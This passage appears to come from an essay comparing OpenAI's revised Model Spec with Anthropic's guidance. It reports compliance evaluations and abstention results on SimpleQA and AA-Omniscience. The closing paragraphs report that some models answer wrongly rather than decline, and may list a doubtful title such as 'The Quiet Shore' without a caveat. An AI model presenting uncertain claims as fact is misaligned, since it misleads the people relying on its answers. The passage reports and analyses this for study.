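OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and kept stronger defaults such as approaching questions objectively. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the levels of authority basically unchanged. The main rules on errors and uncertainty therefore probably survived in some form, but their exact wording may have changed. The advice to avoid percentages, for example, could easily have been removed as style guidance.

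A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. This could help with ambiguous requests such as "list her works". If the user mentioned last week that they were cataloguing Brennick's papers, that is a reason for the model to search, or at least to say what it left out.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach models what to do in difficult cases. The hash examples from 2025 have the same weakness. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A model with an honest character would not claim to remember *The Quiet Shore*, but honesty alone doesn't determine how many uncertain titles it should offer.

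### How closely the models follow the rules

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually describes behaviour the company is aiming for up to three months ahead, so it may not match what current models do. Training can also lag behind the text or accidentally teach something else. OpenAI gives calibrated expression of uncertainty as an example of behaviour that may need its own training techniques.

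In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe measured how often the models comply. They wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
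| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe report improvement in honesty and transparency, but their text has no separate figure for expressing uncertainty. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 percentage points, in the part of the document that includes the rule against factual errors. That part also covers creativity and output formats, so the gap doesn't measure factual accuracy alone.

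We can learn little about bibliographies from these scores. The 596 conversations cover 225 separate points, fewer than three per point, and most involve simple everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute percentages too seriously. The highest-scoring model also did the grading, which may have raised its score, though people had checked the grading notes against sample replies. All six models are now at least a generation old.

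Tests of factual recall can be compared more directly with the rules. OpenAI ranks every wrong answer, hedged or not, below no answer. On SimpleQA, the more cautious GPT-5-mini came much closer to that ranking than o4-mini, which almost never abstained. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the strengths that these newer models share with the larger GPT-6 Astra, but a model can become more factual by knowing more, without getting better at admitting what it doesn't know.

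Anthropic's instruction to admit uncertainty faces the same difficulty. Even Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, answers wrongly more often than it declines to answer. That test used a different model from Opus 5 and didn't include the Claude apps' prompt, so it doesn't show how well the instruction works. The result still suggests a limit, because a model that doesn't recognise *The Quiet Shore* as doubtful can follow Anthropic's prompt exactly and still list it without a caveat.
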